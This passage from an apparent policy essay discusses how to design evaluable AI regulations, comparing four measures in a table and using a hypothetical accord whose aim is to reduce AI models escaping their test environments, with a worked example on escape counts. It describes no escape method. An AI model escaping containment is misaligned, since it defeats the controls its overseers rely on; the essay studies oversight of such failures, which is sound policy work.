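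Governments need evidence about whether a rule works as well as about the danger it addresses, and much of the evidence about the rule can come only from trying it somewhere. A government that waits for proof that a rule works may therefore wait indefinitely. It could instead adopt the rule for a limited period and let it lapse unless an evaluation supports it. However, companies may then do the minimum in the hope that the rule expires.

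### What makes a measure evaluable

A trial of this kind reveals little unless the government prepares the evaluation before the measure takes effect. The evaluation needs a baseline, a stated theory of how the measure is supposed to work, access to data, an independent evaluator, and a review date. The measures discussed above have some of these, but none has all five.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | New York hiring law | EU high-risk duties | White House accord, 2026 |
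|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | No systematic one | No systematic one | Still possible before December 2027 | Partial, from the AI Safety Index |
| **Causal theory** | Mostly vague | Audits and publicity discourage biased software | Checks before sale prevent harm | Auditors find faults and boards have them fixed |
| **Data access** | Whatever companies publish | Published audits, but not who is exempt | Authorities can demand documents | Auditors and boards, with no public reports announced |
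| **Independent evaluator** | None appointed, though academics stepped in | State comptroller | The Commission, which proposed the law | Auditors hired by the companies |
| **Review date** | None | None | August 2029 | None announced |

The AI Safety Index provides a partial baseline for the accord because it graded five of the six signatories, all except Nvidia, on evidence from before they signed. Later editions could show whether their practices improved. Researchers could also compare them with Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign, although companies that sign may differ in other ways from those that don't.

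A causal theory lets an evaluator find out where a measure failed. The accord's theory seems to be that auditors find weak controls, boards have them repaired, and fewer models then escape from their test environments. If escapes continue, the remedy depends on whether the auditors missed the weak controls, the boards ignored the reports, or the escapes had some other cause.

A company can give outsiders access to information without publishing all of it. Publishing a full description of its defences would help attackers, but it could safely publish how many serious faults its auditor found and how many were fixed within 90 days. It could give the full description in confidence to an evaluator with legal powers to check it.

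The evaluator should not depend on the people whose work it judges. Under the accord, companies choose their own auditors and could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The White House negotiated the accord, so it is poorly placed to judge the accord's effects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be more independent, but it would need access to the companies' records.

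A review also has to come late enough for effects to appear. Suppose models at the six companies escape from their test environments a combined average of six times a year, and the accord halves that rate. The expected number of escapes in the first year would be three, but there would be a 15 percent chance of three or fewer even if the accord had changed nothing. Over four years, the expected number would be 12 if the accord halved the rate and 24 if it had no effect. The chance of seeing 12 or fewer if it had no effect would be less than 1 percent, provided that companies reported escapes as fully as before. A first-year review should therefore focus on how many faults the auditors found and how many the companies fixed, and a later one can count the escapes.
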